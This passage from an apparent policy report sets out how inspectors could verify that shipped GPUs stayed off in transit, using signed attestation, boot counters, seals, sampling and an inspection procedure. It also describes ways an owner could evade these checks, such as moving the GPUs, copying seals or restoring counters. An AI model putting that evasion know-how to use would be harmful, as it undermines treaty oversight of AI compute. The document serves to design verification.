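Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat old firmware as insecure as soon as someone finds and fixes a flaw. If that happens on day 5 of a shipment, the owner can't update a GPU in a sealed crate without starting it, which would break the dormancy rule. An agreement would have to specify whether the receipt report still counts.

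### Open roots of trust

Open-source security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let both sides study the design. Some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues that one hardware-security laboratory does about 90% of its attack testing on open hardware, because it is easier to study and its developers respond more readily.

A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it or that it kept no copies of the keys. Still, a boot counter needs very little logic, so a small open chip that only counts boots and signs the total would be closer than a whole GPU to the minimal devices that arms-control researchers have built, although the signing circuit would add complexity.

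### Two independent signers

Each side could instead make its own small device in its own factories and attach it to the GPU's board. The verifier would accept that the chip stayed off only if both devices signed records showing no activity. Suppose each device has a 10% chance of missing a hidden run and signing a false record, and the failures are independent. Both records would be false in 1% of hidden runs, and they would disagree in 18%.

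With a third signer and a majority vote, the verifier would reach the wrong conclusion in 2.8% of hidden runs. That is a higher error rate than with two signers who must both agree, but a single broken device could no longer block an honest owner.

The devices need separate sensors as well as separate keys. If both read the same counter inside the GPU, one false number would make both devices wrong. Cankaya also warns that redundancy works only if the devices don't share vulnerabilities, so they should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

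The owner might fear that the verifier's device is spying. For data centers, Cankaya proposes letting the owner copy and retransmit each outgoing message, which removes signals hidden in its timing or light. A copy goes back to the verifier's device so that it can confirm the content is unchanged. For a crate, the message could have a fixed format containing little more than a time, a sensor reading and a signature.

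### Taking some of the chips apart

Physical examination could catch altered silicon that no signed report would reveal. If a fraction p of the GPUs have been altered, and an examination recognizes an altered one with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

Suppose the owner has altered a tenth of a consignment of 835 GPUs. If every examination is reliable, examining 44 GPUs is enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one altered GPU, as in the search for log entries. If an examination detects only half of the altered GPUs, inspectors need to examine about 90. At $30,000 per GPU, destroying the samples would cost about $1.3 million in the first case and $2.7 million in the second.

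If the maker has put a backdoor in every chip, examining a single GPU is enough to find it, provided the examination can recognize it. If it can't, d is zero and a larger sample doesn't help. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem. Inspectors could detect a replaced chip or an added wire long before they could rule out a change in the doping.

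## How would a shipment be checked at both ends?

Inspectors from the two states need a routine for collecting and comparing whichever signatures the states accept. Companies that buy computers already have a routine for the related problem of checking whether anyone swapped or altered parts between the factory and the buyer.

### What buyers check on arrival

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe a prototype that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built with Dell, Intel, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and other companies. The maker of each laptop or server signs a list of its parts. An administrator who receives the machine then follows four steps:

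1. Obtain the signed list from the machine or the maker's website.
2. Check the maker's signature.
3. Start the machine, read which parts it contains and compare them with the list.
4. Add the machine to the company's inventory.

The list is a platform certificate, a format that the Trusted Computing Group defines. It ties the parts to a root of trust in the machine, such as its TPM, and can include each part's manufacturer, model and serial number. If a reseller later adds memory, a "delta" certificate can record the change.

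These checks protect a buyer from a stranger who tampers with the machine in transit. An owner who secretly trains a model doesn't have to replace any parts, so the certificate would still match, as would the TPM register values that Intel's tools also record before shipping.

Diamond and colleagues simulated a replaced part in two ways: by giving Intel's software the parts list of a different machine, and by changing a virtual machine's hardware. The checks correctly failed both times. The tools can therefore detect an obvious mismatch, but nobody in these tests tried to evade detection.

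Dell sells a similar check called Secured Component Verification. Dell signs a list of the server's parts at the factory and stores it in the management controller, a small separate computer used to control the server remotely. On arrival, software confirms that the controller holds the matching private key and compares the installed parts with the list. Dell (2020) names processors, memory, drives and network cards among the components, but not GPUs. A check limited to those parts could pass even if someone had replaced every GPU, and it would not reveal whether the server had been turned on in transit.

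HPE's Server Configuration Lock comes closer. According to HPE (2024), it stores a fingerprint of the server's processors, memory, expansion cards, firmware and security settings. HPE can set a server to "in-transit" status at the factory and send the password separately to the customer, who enters it at the first boot. The lock also monitors failed password attempts.

The inspectors could choose the password at dispatch and keep it from the owner. If they found the in-transit status already switched off at site B, or a failed attempt in the log, they would know that somebody had started the server. Before relying on this, they would need to test whether the server can run without the password when none of its parts have changed.

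However, the lock compares the parts only when the server starts. If the owner took out the GPUs, ran them elsewhere and put them back, the check at the next start would show no change. Some HPE servers also have a switch that logs each opening of the cover, even when the server is off. The log could reveal that somebody had reached the GPUs, though inspectors would have to confirm that the switch works when the server is unplugged.

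### A procedure for 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an owner ships 1,000 H100s in 125 servers. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, the chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations in ten days, more than eight times the draft's limit for further training of existing models.

At site A, the inspectors would:

1. **Identify each GPU.** They start the servers with their own software and no network connection, then record each GPU's serial number, slot and public identity key. They also move a random sample into their own computer to confirm that the reports come from those GPUs.
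2. **Fix the settings.** They turn on confidential-computing mode and carry out the reset it requires, so that site B won't need an extra one.
3. **Take signed reports.** They send fresh nonces and collect a report from every GPU and every server's TPM, 1,125 in all.
4. **Lodge the anchor.** They store the reports with the inspectorate and give the owner a copy.
5. **Confirm power-off.** They watch a full shutdown, rule out hibernation and disconnect the power cables.
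6. **Seal the servers and crates.** They photograph each seal and record its number.

After the journey, the inspectors at site B would:

7. **Inspect the seals** before opening anything.
8. **Start each server once,** using the same software and settings as at site A, and record any reset they cause.
9. **Take new reports** with new nonces before doing any other work.
10. **Compare the reports with the anchor,** allowing for the starts and resets that the inspectors caused.

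Inspectors can't read the boot records and attestation logs without booting the chips, so even a GPU that stayed off in transit would have a boot count one higher at receipt than at dispatch.

The inspectorate could use the platform certificate format for the anchor. The Trusted Computing Group allows any organization to issue these certificates, so the inspectors could certify each server at dispatch, list its eight GPUs as parts, and attach the signed reports. They wouldn't have to rely on a factory parts list that might be years old.

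Inspecting a large consignment needn't take long. If each server takes 30 minutes and the inspectors can power ten at once, they need 13 rounds, or six and a half hours, at each site. Moving the sample of GPUs and handling the seals would take additional time.

The H100's software already supports part of the procedure. According to Nertney's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (2024), a GPU in confidential-computing mode accepts no work until a user marks it as ready, normally after attestation. The inspectors can collect their reports without marking the GPUs as ready, so the owner can be sure that they ran nothing on them.

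The two sides also have to agree in advance on what counts as a pass. Nertney's guide includes sample code that accepts a result if the software finds an NVIDIA GPU and obtains a report from it. The guide also lists 28 claims that a developer can require, including a matching nonce, a valid certificate chain and matching measurements. An inspector who used the sample policy could accept a GPU whose measurements didn't match.

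### The same hidden run with three kinds of GPU

On day 2, the owner opens the crates and moves all 1,000 GPUs into other servers. The owner trains a model on them until day 12, then puts the GPUs back and replaces the seals with copies.

With GPUs as NVIDIA sells them today, the inspectors at site B would probably find 1,000 matching reports. The 125 TPMs would also show the expected counts, because they count only starts of the original servers, which stayed off while the owner ran the GPUs elsewhere. The only evidence of the run would be a flaw in the copied seals or an entry in a cover log.

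If NVIDIA had released firmware that adds a signed boot count, all 1,000 GPUs would show at least 43 instead of 42, whichever servers the owner used. But the firmware would have to keep the count somewhere on existing hardware. If it used a memory chip on the card, the owner could copy that chip's contents before the run and write them back afterward. Storing the count in fuses inside the GPU would make this harder, because nobody can restore a blown fuse, but each start would use one up. The GPU would also have to block older firmware that doesn't count starts.

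In the third case, the GPUs have new hardware that blocks work until it has stored a log entry. The inspectors expect one new entry, from starting the GPUs themselves, but they also find entries from the hidden run. If the GPUs also have a protected clock and measure their own work, the entries could show that the run lasted ten days.

Some current products won't run under certain conditions. HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* describes an option that stops a server from booting if a component fails authentication. An administrator can change this option, just as a user can mark an H100 as ready for work. In the new GPU, the rule would have to be built into the silicon so that the owner couldn't turn it off.

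| GPUs in the shipment | What the check can detect | What it misses | What someone must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold today | A replaced GPU, altered firmware that is still installed, and starts that a server's TPM counts | A run in another server, if the seals and cover logs show nothing | Inspection software and an agreed procedure |
| Firmware adds a signed boot count | Also, a start of the GPU in any server | The length of a run, and any run after which the owner restores the old count | New firmware, protected storage and a block on older versions |
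| New hardware stores an entry before accepting work | Also, the time and size of each run, if the chip measures them | Successful attacks on the silicon or its keys, and backdoors from the maker | A new chip, which both sides would have to test |

The second option would offer the largest improvement for the least new hardware, provided that existing GPUs can store the count securely. Probably only the manufacturer knows whether they can. If they can't, both improved versions would have to wait for new chips, and inspectors of today's GPUs would rely mostly on seals.

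### Consistent, inconsistent and inconclusive results

In a server-checking design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs, the server either accepts a component or decides on a remedy. Inspectors also need to distinguish between types of failure, because a GPU that can't produce a report is different from one whose report shows an extra start.

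| Result | What the inspectors found | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | All the required reports arrived, and they match the anchor once the inspectors subtract their own starts | Accept the GPU and keep both sets of reports |
| Inconsistent | Valid evidence contradicts the dispatch record, such as an extra start or a different identity key | Keep the GPU off, secure the logs and seals, and ask the owner for repair or customs records |
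| Inconclusive | Required evidence is missing or unreadable, for example because the GPU won't start | Save what they can read, then look for a fault in an agreed order |

With today's GPUs, an agreement should not treat a consistent result as proof of dormancy.

Many failed checks have innocent causes. Dell warns that its check fails if an administrator has disabled certain USB ports, and that a removed drive can produce incorrect results. According to Dell's *SCV 1.6 Release Notes* (2022), the wrong credentials or a missing license can produce an error message that mentions only "internal issues" and suggests trying again later. An inspector who saw this message would have no reason to suspect a hidden run, but would still lack evidence that the chip had stayed off.

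Certificates can also cause false alarms. Diamond and colleagues advise users to get the correct certificate chain from the manufacturer, because a genuine machine can fail the check without it. They note that replacing a broken component causes later checks to fail until somebody updates the parts list. HPE tells customers to investigate a mismatch to find out whether it came from an approved change or tampering.

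Nertney explains that when a GPU is in confidential-computing mode, the driver sets up an encrypted session with it and destroys the session's keys when the driver shuts down. The GPU can't start a new session until a reset has wiped it. If an inspector let the driver close between two reports, the next attempt could fail until someone reset the GPU. That reset might raise the boot count to 43 and make it look as if an honest owner had turned the chip on in transit. Persistence mode avoids this by keeping the driver loaded.

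A restart is a reasonable remedy for such faults, but it can destroy evidence. For example, if the owner hibernated a server after a hidden run, its TPM would reveal this only until the next full start. The inspectors should therefore take these steps in order:

1. Save the error messages and every report they can still obtain, beginning with the TPM's.
2. Check the settings, passwords, certificates and software versions.
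3. Switch the server off completely, start it again and record the extra start.
4. Test the GPU in the inspectors' own computer.
5. If it still fails, keep it off and send it to a laboratory that both sides accept.

### If 5 GPUs in 1,000 don't match

Suppose 0.5% of honest GPUs still have a discrepancy that these steps can't explain. An inspectorate would have to measure the real rate in trial shipments. At 0.5%, an average of 5 of the 1,000 GPUs would need further investigation. About 99.3% of honest shipments would have at least one unexplained discrepancy, so a rule that rejected the whole shipment for a single one would reject nearly all of them.

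The inspectors can instead calculate how much computing the five GPUs could have done. If all five had trained for the full fortnight, they would have performed about 6 × 10^21 operations, which is below the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft begins to require monitoring. The inspectors could therefore release the other 995 and hold the five. An owner who ships often could exploit this allowance, since five GPUs on each of 20 trips could perform a total of 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so the inspectorate would need to keep a running total for each owner.

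The number of discrepancies also matters. If faults occur independently at the assumed rate, about one honest shipment in 200 would have 12 or more. But a wrong setting can affect all eight GPUs in a server, so inspectors should first check whether the failures share a server, a crate or a software version. Eight unreadable GPUs in one server suggest a fault in that server, while one extra start on each of 64 GPUs from eight separate crates would be much harder to explain as an accident.

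An owner could also break GPUs after a hidden run so that the check is inconclusive instead of inconsistent. Destroying all 1,000 GPUs, at $30,000 each, would cost $30 million, and inspectors would be very likely to notice. Breaking a few would be cheaper, so unreadable GPUs should count toward the limit on discrepancies.

### Combining the reports with a seal

A seal can protect against cheating that a signed report may miss. If it prevents access to the GPUs, the owner can't run them in another server, rewrite a memory chip or spend two weeks trying to extract a key. It also works while the hardware is off, and inspectors can examine it without turning anything on.

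An intact seal doesn't prove that the right GPUs are inside the crate, or that nobody got in another way. The signed reports can confirm each GPU's identity, and a boot count can reveal that a GPU was run even if the owner replaced the seal with a perfect copy. If the seal is intact but the count is too high, the inspectors should check whether their colleagues at site A forgot to record a start. If not, they should examine the seal and the crate for signs of tampering.

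Electronic evidence is also useful when a seal is broken for an innocent reason. Suppose customs officers cut open ten crates to check the contents. With today's GPUs, the inspectors could no longer rule out a hidden run, so the result for those crates would be inconclusive. If every GPU in the crates had a trustworthy boot count of 42, the owner would still have good evidence that nobody had started the GPUs.
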